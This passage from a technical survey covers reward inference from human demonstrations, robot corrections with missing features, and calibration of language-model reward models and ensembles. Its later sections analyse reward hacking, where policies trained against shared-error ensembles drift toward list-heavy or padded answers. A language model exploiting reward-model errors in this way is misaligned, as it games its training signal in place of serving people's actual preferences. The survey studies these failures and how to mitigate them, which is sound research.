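Their method looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them, and it uses simulated demonstrations to estimate how much variation to expect. The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. The analysis assigns the named feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the original ones, and does the opposite for the other features. If the person still keeps no particular distance from the laptop, the analyst can conclude that the distance doesn't matter to her. In simulations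 with a robot arm, the method started with ten demonstrations and requested up to five more. It recovered the reward better than requests about random features did in nearly all conditions.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when people received no guidance, and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot carry out what it had learned. Much of the gain came from the assumed β values. When all demonstrations had equal weights, the reward got worse by 0.017 even after the robot named the feature. When the special weights were used in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The researchers had also told participants that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one, so the study couldn't test whether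 the method distinguishes real indifference from inattention.

| Method | Separate β for | What separates the reward from the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Carreno-Medrano and colleagues | Each person | Limits on the size of the weights |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Each kind of feedback | Tasks with known rewards |
| Beliaev and Pedarsani | Each demonstrator | Errors are small and cancel out |
| Merker and colleagues | Each feature | People attend to what the robot names |

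All four studies evaluate estimates or policies, and none reports how often an interval for the reward contains the true value. A low fitted β may also occur because the candidate rewards lack a feature the person cares about.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Each method in the table relies on an assumption that cannot come from the demonstrations. The bus example shows why one is needed. If β could be negative, a reward of −1 with β = −0.405 would predict that 60% of travellers take route A, just as a reward of +1 with β = 0.405 does. Under a prior that treats positive and negative β alike, the odds between the two rewards would stay at 1 to 1 however many travellers the analyst watched. Requiring β to be positive means assuming that people tend to choose what is better for them.

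Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as any function that turns a reward into a policy, and ask which pairs of planner and reward reproduce a person's policy. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy.

One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would exclude such planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Take the pair that correctly describes a person's values and biases. A program for this pair needs only a few more instructions to compute the person's policy and then output one of these degenerate explanations:

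- The person follows this policy whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The person maximises immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
- The person minimises immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest. The correct pair also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which both the reward and the planner's use of it have the opposite sign. Suppose the programs for these two pairs differ in length by at most ten bits, and the prior halves the probability for each extra bit. The odds between the person's values and their opposite are then at most about 1,000 to 1 in either direction, and no observation changes them.

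Potential shaping also leaves behaviour unchanged, but demonstrations in a second environment can often resolve that ambiguity. A second environment need not help here, because the mirror image makes the same predictions in every environment. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct pair is very short. It is a conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, supported by how much detail it takes to describe human biases. The result about the mirror image doesn't need that conjecture.

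### An attempt to learn the biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with a neural network. They had to assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. That still allows the mirror image, in which the demonstrator minimizes the negated reward, so they added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the analyst knows the reward in some tasks and can train the planner on those. The second is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, in which case training starts from a planner that imitates an optimal agent.

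The experiments used 8,000 demonstrations in 14×14 gridworlds from each of twelve simulated demonstrators. The demonstrators included myopic, overconfident, underconfident and hyperbolically discounting planners, with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows the true reward obtained by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| How the network modelled the demonstrator | Average over all demonstrators |
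|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned with the reward, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned with the reward, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

Learning the planner helped only with one of the extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues were fairly pessimistic because the network was an imprecise planner. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning model reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the version with known rewards. The exact model was much less robust, though, averaging 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators and falling to about 9% for two of the noisy ones. These results favour learning when the analyst doesn't know how noisy the demonstrator is. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may not plan in the same way across tasks.

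### Predicting better and inferring worse

The network trained from scratch predicted behaviour best. In gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the network that started from an optimal planner. But the reward inferred by the network trained from scratch was almost useless for planning, so choosing between the two networks by predictive accuracy would have meant choosing the worse reward.

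Steinhardt and Evans had warned of this two years earlier. In their example of the 99 days of boring work, a model with the right goal for the person but the wrong timing for two steps predicts fewer days correctly than a model in which she enjoys the work. They argue that a correct account of someone's goals need not predict the details of her behaviour better, and cite the history of language modelling, where simple models that treated text as a chain of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure.

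Steinhardt and Evans also argue that the problem can persist even with unlimited data. In their example, a smoker named Bob would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including unobserved ones. People who doubt that theory rely on what they know about addiction and how choices relate to values. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that a test of prediction could capture this knowledge.

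Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the problem hopeless, and suggest looking for the weakest assumptions about planners and rewards that would make it possible to infer the rest from data. The results of Shah and colleagues suggest that fairly modest assumptions can help a lot. Tasks with known rewards are especially useful because they can expose a mistake that demonstrators share. Suppose the analyst pays other travellers to arrive early, using the same map. When B is the faster route, 60% of them still take A, and when A is faster, 80% do. The original 60–40 split is then evidence for B, with odds of about 35,000 to 1. This calculation assumes that the map misleads paid and unpaid travellers equally. If the payment makes people study the map more carefully, the analyst will underestimate how badly it misleads everyone else.

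## Robot studies in which the true reward is missing from the hypothesis space

A low fitted β may mean that a person is careless or that she cares about something the robot cannot represent. Robotics researchers at Berkeley have used low values of β as a sign that a feature may be missing, and have tested this with people who guided and pushed a robot arm by hand.

### A push for a reason the robot doesn't know

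Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee to the table at a slight tilt, and its hypothesis space includes only rewards that depend on the cup's height above the table. A person takes hold of the arm and turns the cup upright, which also lifts it a few centimetres. Because the robot has no feature for tilt, it attributes the correction to height and infers that the person wants the coffee carried higher. On the next trip, it carries the cup higher but still tilted.

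Keeping a full posterior over rewards doesn't help when the true reward is missing from the hypothesis space. The posterior only reflects how well each candidate fits relative to the others, so it can concentrate on one of them even when they all fit badly.

In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) simulated a robot arm that infers its user's goal and helps her reach it. The arm's hypothesis space contained two goals, and the researchers moved the arm along the best path to a third. The posterior probability of one of the known goals quickly rose to 1. A robot that shared control according to that probability would have taken full control and moved toward the wrong goal. An estimate of β stayed low for both known goals, and a robot that relied on it would have left the user in control.

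### From wasted effort to an estimate of β

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, measure how much of a person's effort the known features can account for. When someone pushes the arm, the robot does the following:

1. It records the push $u$, a list of torques at its joints, and calculates how the push would bend its planned path.
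2. It computes the features of the bent path, such as its total height above the table.
3. It searches for the smallest push $u^*$ that would have produced the same feature values.
4. It converts the excess effort into an estimate of β:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of torques, and λ sets how much the model assumes people mind effort.

The formula is a maximum-likelihood estimate. In the model, the person first decides which feature values she wants and then chooses a push that achieves them, with a Boltzmann preference for less effort. All the pushes she chooses among have the same feature values, so the reward cancels. The probability density of $u$ is then approximately proportional to $\beta^{k/2}e^{-\beta\lambda(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)}$, and maximizing it over $\beta$ gives $\hat\beta$.

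For example, suppose pushes have two dimensions, λ is 1 and the only feature is height. A push of 3 units down and half a unit sideways has an excess of only 9.25 − 9 = 0.25, so $\hat\beta$ is 4. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has an excess of 25 − 9 = 16, so $\hat\beta$ is about 0.06.

The robot also needs to know how low is too low. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, and fitted one distribution of $\hat\beta$ to pushes about a known feature and another to pushes about a missing one. From these distributions and the change in features, the robot computes the probability $w$ that a new push concerns a feature it knows. It then updates its weights:

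$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta-\alpha\,w\,(\Phi_{\text{bent}}-\Phi_{\text{planned}}).$$

The weights are costs, so pushing the cup down raises the cost of height. The constant α is a step size. Ordinary learning from corrections sets $w=1$ for every push, whereas this robot barely changes its weights when $w$ is close to 0. The robot computes a single estimate of the weights rather than a posterior, because a joint posterior would take too long to compute while the person is holding the arm.

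### Two groups of twelve people correcting the arm

The pushes used to fit the distributions came from 12 people, who each corrected the cup's height, its angle or its distance from a person. $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the known features appreciably, so an ordinary learner would have inferred wrong preferences about those known features.

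Another 12 people then corrected a robot by pushing it while it learned. In two tasks it carried a cup too high above the table, and in two others it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's hypothesis space included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. The participants watched the faulty motion and the desired one before intervening. They used both the ordinary learner and the one that estimates β, without knowing how either worked.

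Bobu and colleagues measured how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the desired path. When the relevant feature was missing from the hypothesis space, this error was significantly lower with estimated β (p = 0.001), and the weights varied less during learning. When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. With 12 participants, that doesn't establish that the two methods perform equally well.

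In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning by the robot that estimated β. They did not rate it significantly higher at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, since a robot with no feature for tilt can avoid learning something false by discounting a push, but it still can't learn to hold the cup upright.

### Whole demonstrations

When a person demonstrates the whole task, the robot can do its calculations afterwards, so Bobu and colleagues compute a joint posterior over the weights and β on a grid of 19 weight combinations and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They approximate the normalizing constant with 1,500 sampled trajectories. The robot raises an alarm if the most probable β is below a threshold for every weight combination.

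The weight vector has a fixed nonzero norm, so no candidate reward can give zero weight to all the known features. The model represents that case with a β near zero instead. Every weight vector then predicts nearly the same random behaviour, so the posterior over the weights stays close to the prior.

Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's hypothesis space covered efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop.

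| Instruction to participants | Does the robot have the feature? | Inference from single demonstrations | Inference from all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | Right weights and high β in 10 of 12 cases | Right weights, somewhat lower β |
| Keep away from your body | No | Low β for all weights | Low β, with more certainty |
| Keep away from your body, from another starting point | No | High β on the laptop in some cases, low β in others | Low β, slightly favouring the laptop |
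| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | Right weights, fairly high β |

The third row shows the most dangerous failure. From the new starting point, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot's posterior therefore concentrated on the wrong explanation, that the laptop was what mattered, and β did not reveal the error.

The fourth row shows the opposite mistake, in which relevant behaviour looks irrelevant. The height feature sums the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the optimal demonstration drops the cup to table level immediately and then slides it along. People lowered it gradually, which seems a sensible way to carry coffee, but their demonstrations looked noisy to the robot.

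### When β gives the wrong signal

Corrections can mislead the robot in the same way. $\hat\beta$ varied widely for relevant pushes because some people pushed more efficiently than others. Someone who wants the cup lower but pushes mostly sideways can produce the same low $\hat\beta$ as someone correcting a tilt, and the robot will then discount a correction it should have learned from.

The robot computes $\hat\beta$ separately for each feature because people often change several by accident, but this also causes a problem when a person deliberately corrects two at once. Suppose that in the earlier example the person pushed 4 units sideways to move the cup away from a laptop, and the robot has a feature for the laptop. None of her effort was wasted, but $\hat\beta$ is still 0.06 for height and only 0.11 for the laptop.

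A missing feature can also go undetected if the known features explain part of the behaviour. Suppose a person with β = 1 chooses among four routes, which pass either close to or far from a laptop and either close to or far from her body. Avoiding the laptop is worth 1 to her and avoiding her body is worth 3, so she avoids the laptop 73% of the time and her body 95% of the time. A robot that models only the laptop feature, with its weight fixed at 1, infers β = 1, exactly as it would if she cared about nothing else. Comparing the robot's predictions with her behaviour would reveal the problem, because it predicts that she will take a route close to her body half the time.

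Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a rich set of candidates may always contain one that explains a single demonstration, so detecting a missing feature takes many varied demonstrations. They also note that the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong demonstrator model. For example, it could flag a myopic person whose goals the robot represents perfectly.

### Teaching the robot what it lacks

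Once β is low, the robot can ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person teaches the missing feature directly. To teach distance from a laptop, for instance, she starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along each movement.

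Twelve people taught three features on a simulated arm, using ten movements per feature. The features they taught had much smaller errors than an untrained network and came fairly close to features taught by the researchers. But the researchers had told participants which features to teach, whereas someone correcting a robot at home has to work out what she objects to. A longer follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also built rewards entirely from taught features. This usually worked better than learning from demonstrations alone, but the advantage was less clear when novices had taught the features.

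*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) offers another remedy, for confusion between correlated features. The robot's motion stays fixed while a person rearranges the scene until that motion is acceptable. The researchers tested this with a cup next to a laptop, where only the laptop mattered. None of their models could identify from the arm's movements which object to avoid. When the laptop moved and the cup stayed put, one model learned roughly the right feature, while two others learned to avoid too large an area. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it is not yet known whether other people's edits would be as informative.

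A feature can also be among the candidates but poorly taught. Merker and colleagues built their robot to detect such features by looking for those that vary too much across demonstrations. In a sequel, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same researchers use that diagnosis to edit the posterior. They keep what the demonstrations revealed about well-taught features, make the distribution flat for poorly taught ones, and pull toward zero the weights of features that a language model labels irrelevant. The robot then asks the person to choose between pairs of trajectories.

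In simulations, the robot performed 13% better after five questions with the edited posterior than with the original, averaged over 20 conditions. Much of the gain appears to come from discarding misleading information about the neglected features, which suggests the original posterior was too narrow for those features. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the edit discards good information, and the robot performs worse until the person's answers replace it. The edited posterior also helped in a study with 12 people, but the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis in that study.

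None of the three 2026 studies tests whether a robot can detect that a feature is missing altogether. Merker and colleagues assume that the list of candidate features is complete, and Ngui and colleagues assume that the person already knows what to teach.

### Whose reward counts as true

People make errors that the programmers of simulated demonstrators may not think of, such as changing two features by accident or lowering a cup more gradually than is optimal under the formula. But a real person's reward is hard to know. Bobu and colleagues assigned the goal of each task because participants might otherwise have had different preferences. Even then, someone asked to protect a laptop may also keep hot coffee away from herself, so that she is not acting on the assigned reward. If she follows her own preferences instead, the experimenter has no known reward to compare the posterior with.

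Coverage is hard to measure in these studies. When the robot lacks the relevant feature, no credible region over its candidates can contain the true reward, however wide it is. When the robot has the feature, an experimenter could count how often a 90% region contains the assigned weights, provided she trusts participants to pursue them. But each task has only one assigned reward, so the count would measure coverage for that reward, not the average over the prior. Twelve participants are also too few. If the region contained the assigned weights for 11 of them, the actual coverage could plausibly be from 62% to 99.8%.

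The experimenters could more easily check $w$, the probability that a push concerns a known feature, because they know what they asked each person to correct. If $w$ is calibrated, about 80% of pushes with $w$ near 80% should concern a known feature. Bobu and colleagues do not report this comparison, and a good result might not carry over to a home. Their robot starts by treating known and missing features as equally likely, which matches a study where it lacks the feature in half the tasks. If a particular $\hat\beta$ is four times as likely for a known feature as for a missing one, the robot sets $w$ to 80%. In a home where only one push in ten concerns a known feature, the correct probability would be 31%.

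## Calibration of language-model reward models and ensembles

Developers of language models also infer rewards from human behaviour, but they record people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that gives any response a score, and then train the language model to write responses with high scores. An overconfident reward model is dangerous because training tends to push the language model towards responses whose scores are too high, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation.

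### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β fixed at 1, which sets the units of the score. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

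The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it. Such a shift doesn't matter for a single model, but different shifts can make several models appear to disagree. Suppose three models give a pair of responses scores of 1 and 0, 6 and 5, and −3 and −4. All three prefer the first response by 1 point, yet their scores for it have a standard deviation of 4.5. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent these arbitrary shifts by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

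A single fitted model doesn't show how well the data support its scores. The probability in the formula describes how divided annotators are, which is a different kind of uncertainty. The best-fitting score difference is 0 whether 5 out of 10 annotators prefer the first response or 500 out of 1,000 do. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the difference would be about 0.63 in the first case and 0.063 in the second, but the fitted model outputs 50% in both.

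### Substitutes for a posterior

Computing an exact posterior over the millions or billions of parameters in such a network is impractical. The most common substitute is a reward ensemble, with the disagreement among its members serving as the standard deviation. The members usually start from the same pretrained language model and differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. A developer can also pretrain a separate base model for each member, but this takes far more computation. Attaching several final layers, called heads, to one shared network reduces the computation.

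A Bayesian last layer puts a posterior on the weights of the final layer and keeps the rest of the network fixed. The fixed part turns each response into a list of features $h$, and the score is a weighted sum $w^\top h$. If the posterior for $w$ is normal with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, the score has mean $m^\top h$ and variance $h^\top Sh$. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) recommends this as one practical option because it needs only one pass through the network, but does not measure its calibration. Like the robots' posteriors over a fixed list of features, a Bayesian last layer cannot represent uncertainty about a missing feature.

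### Disagreement between members and actual error

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested ensembles on human comparisons of summaries. Each member started from the same pretrained model with a new final layer and was trained on a random half of the data. The averaged predictions were well calibrated. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators chose it about 70% of the time.

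The disagreement between members was much less useful. Using it to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. To measure errors directly, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" model on all the human data, used it to label a smaller data set, and trained ensembles on those labels. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. They suspect that the members are too similar because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model.

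A correlation of 0.36 does not by itself show that the disagreement was miscalibrated. An exactly correct posterior might have a standard deviation of 1 for half of the comparisons and 2 for the other half. The rank correlation between its standard deviation and the size of its errors would then be only about 0.35, because even a wide distribution is often centred near the truth. A more direct test would count how often the oracle's score difference falls within the ensemble's 90% range, but Gleave and Irving do not report this.

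Ensembles can still improve the responses that a system selects. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained groups of five smaller models on its preferences. They generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest ensemble score. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, ensembles improved the true reward by up to about 75% over a single model. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, prevented over-optimisation, while the plain mean did not. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, these two methods prevented over-optimisation only with a small penalty for departing from the original model.

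*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a similar design and found that three heads on one network reached about the same true score as three separate networks.

Random flips are a mild kind of annotator error. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the better response is still more likely to be labeled as better in every comparison, so the flips do not systematically push all five models toward the same wrong preference. Coste and colleagues chose this rate because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time, but human mistakes may not be random.

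### Errors that members share

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models. At each size, the accuracy of the 25 reward models on held-out data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same responses.

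Ensembles were more useful when their members were pretrained separately. In a summarization task, a larger reward model scored the summaries selected by a single reward model above those of the original system 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds.

But even separately pretrained members shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against such an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Annotators had shown no preference for lists, so the models must have extrapolated in the same wrong direction. In a second task, summaries doubled in length, which exaggerated a slight preference for longer summaries in the data. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter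 and left out numbers. The individual members showed the same tendencies, so averaging them did not help.

To see what this does to calibration, write a member's score as $r_m=r^*+b+e_m$, where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is the error that all members share and $e_m$ is the member's own error. In a large ensemble the average of the $e_m$ is close to zero, so the mean score is close to $r^*+b$. The truth then lies a distance $b$ from the mean, while the members' spread depends only on $e_m$. The spread is right when the two errors have equal variance across responses, and too narrow when the shared error is larger. For normal errors, the ensemble's 90% ranges have the following coverage:

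| Shared part of a member's error variance | Coverage of the true reward |
|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 59% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 100% | 0% |

Adding members of the same kind does not change these figures. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that if the members' errors are unbiased, training against a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward. Reward hacking persists if the members share errors.

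They also prove that the harm from a wrong reward grows exponentially as the penalty for departing from the original language model weakens. With penalty weight λ, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a response's score is too high by 1, its odds relative to a correctly scored response are too high by a factor of 2.7 at λ = 1 and 55 at λ = 0.25. Penalizing disagreement among the reward models does not reduce this effect if they all make the same error.

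### Ten heads on a frozen network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much scores vary across an ensemble that takes little compute to train. They trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small language model, then froze the network, attached nine more heads and trained all ten on about 50,000 comparisons. For preferred responses in four benchmark data sets, the variance of the ten scores was mostly between 3 and 14, and the median variance was at least 3.8 in every data set.

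Part of this variance could come from the harmless constant for each prompt, so they also computed the variance of the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses, and it too was substantial. If the standard deviation of this difference were 2, one head might predict an even split among annotators while another, one standard deviation higher, predicted that 88% would choose the preferred response.

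It is unclear what the spread represents. The heads were trained on the same data and shared every feature, so they differed only in their random starting weights and in the first head's earlier training. With the network frozen, the loss is a convex function of each head's weights, so fully trained heads would agree wherever the data determine the answer. These heads were trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of their disagreement may be left over from the starting weights. The spread also excludes any error in the shared features. It could therefore be too wide for some responses and too narrow for others. Banerjee and colleagues did not test whether the heads disagree more where they are wrong.

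They did find the variance useful in training. They fine-tuned 80 copies of GPT-2, a small, older language model, with a stronger penalty on departures from the original model where the heads disagreed, and another 80 with the ordinary penalty. A larger reward model scored 5% of the first group below the original, compared with 29% of the second. But in the algorithm as the paper describes it, the ordinary penalty has a weight of 1, while the variance-based penalty is weighted by the variance, which averaged above 4 on the benchmarks. The first group's advantage may therefore come partly from staying closer to the original model overall.

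### Reward models that predict success

Calibration is easier to measure for process reward models, which score partial solutions to problems with known answers. One can interpret the score as the probability that a language model continuing from that point will reach the correct answer. Researchers check the score by generating many continuations and comparing it with the fraction that are correct.

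*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared process reward models' estimates of the chance of success with actual success rates for six language models on two sets of mathematics problems. The main reward model overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. One reason is that success depends on which language model continues the solution, and the reward model doesn't have this information.

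They corrected the scores by training a new final layer for each language model on continuations from 500 other problems. The new layer predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. For the 10% quantile, the loss is 0.9 per unit of overestimation and 0.1 per unit of underestimation, so it is lowest when a tenth of the actual success rates lie below the prediction.

The table shows three of their twelve comparisons, with the 50% quantile as the corrected prediction. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted and observed success rates. The calibration error is the average gap between prediction and outcome across bins of predictions, with bins weighted either equally or by the number of predictions they contain.

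| Language model and problems | Brier score | Calibration error, weighted by number | Calibration error, bins equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.279 → 0.184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME (harder) | 0.227 → 0.041 | 0.284 → 0.078 | 0.458 → 0.399 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME (harder) | 0.414 → 0.069 | 0.508 → 0.069 | 0.368 → 0.126 |

The second row shows why the choice of measure matters. After correction, most predictions for Llama-3.1-8B were close to the observed rates, but the average gap across bins was still 40 percentage points, so the large errors must be in bins with few predictions. If those bins contain the high scores, a search for the best response would select from them.

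Some of the improvement is also easy to obtain. For Llama-3.2-1B on the harder problems, the Brier score fell from 0.194 to 0.003, but this model solves only 0.4% of them, so always predicting failure would score about as well.

Overconfident scores greatly reduced accuracy when Park and colleagues used them to decide how many solutions to generate. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, a system needs 7 attempts if each has a 50% chance of success and 44 if each has a 10% chance. With the original scores, Llama-3.2-1B made about one attempt per MATH500 problem and answered 23% correctly. With the corrected scores, it averaged 41 attempts and answered 46% correctly, close to the 48% it achieved with a fixed 64 attempts.

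### A Bayesian process reward model

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability-and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, treat 20 heads on one network as 20 hypotheses about the chance of success. Each head includes a fixed random network, which keeps the heads from becoming identical. A second network learns how much weight to give each head for a given partial solution. Its training target comes from the binomial likelihood: if $K$ of $N$ continuations succeeded and head $m$ predicted $r_m$, the weight is proportional to

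$$\left[r_m^{K}(1-r_m)^{N-K}\right]^{1/0.05}.$$

This formula uses a power of 20 where Bayes' rule would use 1, so it counts 16 continuations as 320. If 8 of 16 succeeded, and one head predicted 50% and another 60%, the correct odds would favor the first head by 1.4 to 1, but the formula gives nearly 700 to 1. A further step shifts weight toward heads with lower predictions to counteract overestimation. Qiao and colleagues chose both settings because those settings selected the best answers in tests, so the resulting weights are not posterior probabilities in the ordinary sense.

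The Brier score averaged 0.173 over four benchmarks of problems with images, compared with 0.209 for a standard process reward model. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25 at worst. The Brier score tests only the weighted average of the heads, so a good score is no evidence that the spread of the weights is right.

Training on data from the evaluated language model helped more than the Bayesian weighting. In the main test, the training labels came from an earlier series of models. In an appendix, Qiao and colleagues instead trained the weighting network on the evaluated model's own continuations, and the Brier score fell to 0.123.

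### Pessimism needs the right variance

Developers often lower the score of a response when the ensemble disagrees about it. Hahami and colleagues derive how large the deduction should be by imagining an adversary who can make the reward distribution worse but pays for each departure from the stated one. If they give the adversary's cost the same weight λ as the penalty on the language model, the adjusted score is

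$$\tilde r=-\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right],$$

which equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$ when the reward distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For an ensemble, the formula approaches the mean score as λ grows and the lowest score as λ shrinks, so it includes two of the rules that Coste and colleagues tested as special cases.

If the ensemble's variance estimate is wrong, the deduction can favor the wrong response. Suppose λ is 0.25, one response has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and a safer one has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2. The adjusted scores are 1 and 1.92, so the safer response wins. If the ensemble underestimates both standard deviations by half, the scores become 2.5 and 1.98, and the riskier response wins. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate a relative error of about 71% with five members,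 even if the members are independent draws from the correct distribution.

Some miscalibration has been attributed to the Bradley–Terry loss, on the grounds that it treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. The loss does this only if the developer reduces the annotators' votes to a majority verdict. If every vote counts separately, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of votes.

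### Predicting annotators and learning what they value

Agreement with held-out labels measures how well a reward model predicts annotators' choices, not whether those choices reflect what the annotators value. Gleave and Irving describe earlier work in which researchers collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, and the resulting system simply learned to copy the opening sentences of each article. Those researchers attributed this to time pressure on the annotators, since a copied sentence is a quick sign that a summary is accurate.

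Suppose 70% of hurried annotators prefer a copied extract to a rewritten summary, but only 40% would if they had time to read both carefully. The Bradley–Terry difference in favour of the extract is 0.85 for hurried choices and −0.41 for careful ones. After 10,000 hurried comparisons, the posterior is centred near 0.85 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The model predicts held-out hurried labels well, and all members of an ensemble give nearly the same answer, even if their base models were pretrained differently. More hurried comparisons would not reveal that the estimate has the wrong sign for careful preferences.

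A larger reward model trained on the same labels is a poor check for this problem because it learns the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a general language model that had not seen their preference data as a judge, and it revealed more reward hacking than their larger reward model did. However, its judgments don't directly measure what people value. To detect the annotators' mistake, a developer could give some annotators more time, or ask them to compare summaries that someone has already checked for accuracy against the article.

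## Acting cautiously or abstaining on the strength of a reward posterior

Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent needs only the posterior mean if it maximises expected reward and cannot learn anything more before it acts. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) warn in *Inverse Reward Design* that such an agent ignores all the uncertainty in the posterior. Adding a safe default, such as standing still, doesn't change this by itself, because the agent still compares the default with other plans by their mean rewards. The width of the posterior matters only if the agent is risk-averse, can ask someone before acting, or follows a rule that selects the default when harm is too likely.

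### Averaging over the worst 10%

A common form of risk aversion replaces the mean with the average over the worst part of the posterior, called the conditional value at risk or CVaR. If $\rho(\pi,R)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, and $q$ is the share of the posterior that counts as the worst part, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(\pi)=\max_\sigma\Big\{\sigma-\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}\big[\max(0,\,\sigma-\rho(\pi,R))\big]\Big\}.$$

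With $q=0.1$, the best σ is the 10th percentile of the return, and the formula gives the average return below it.

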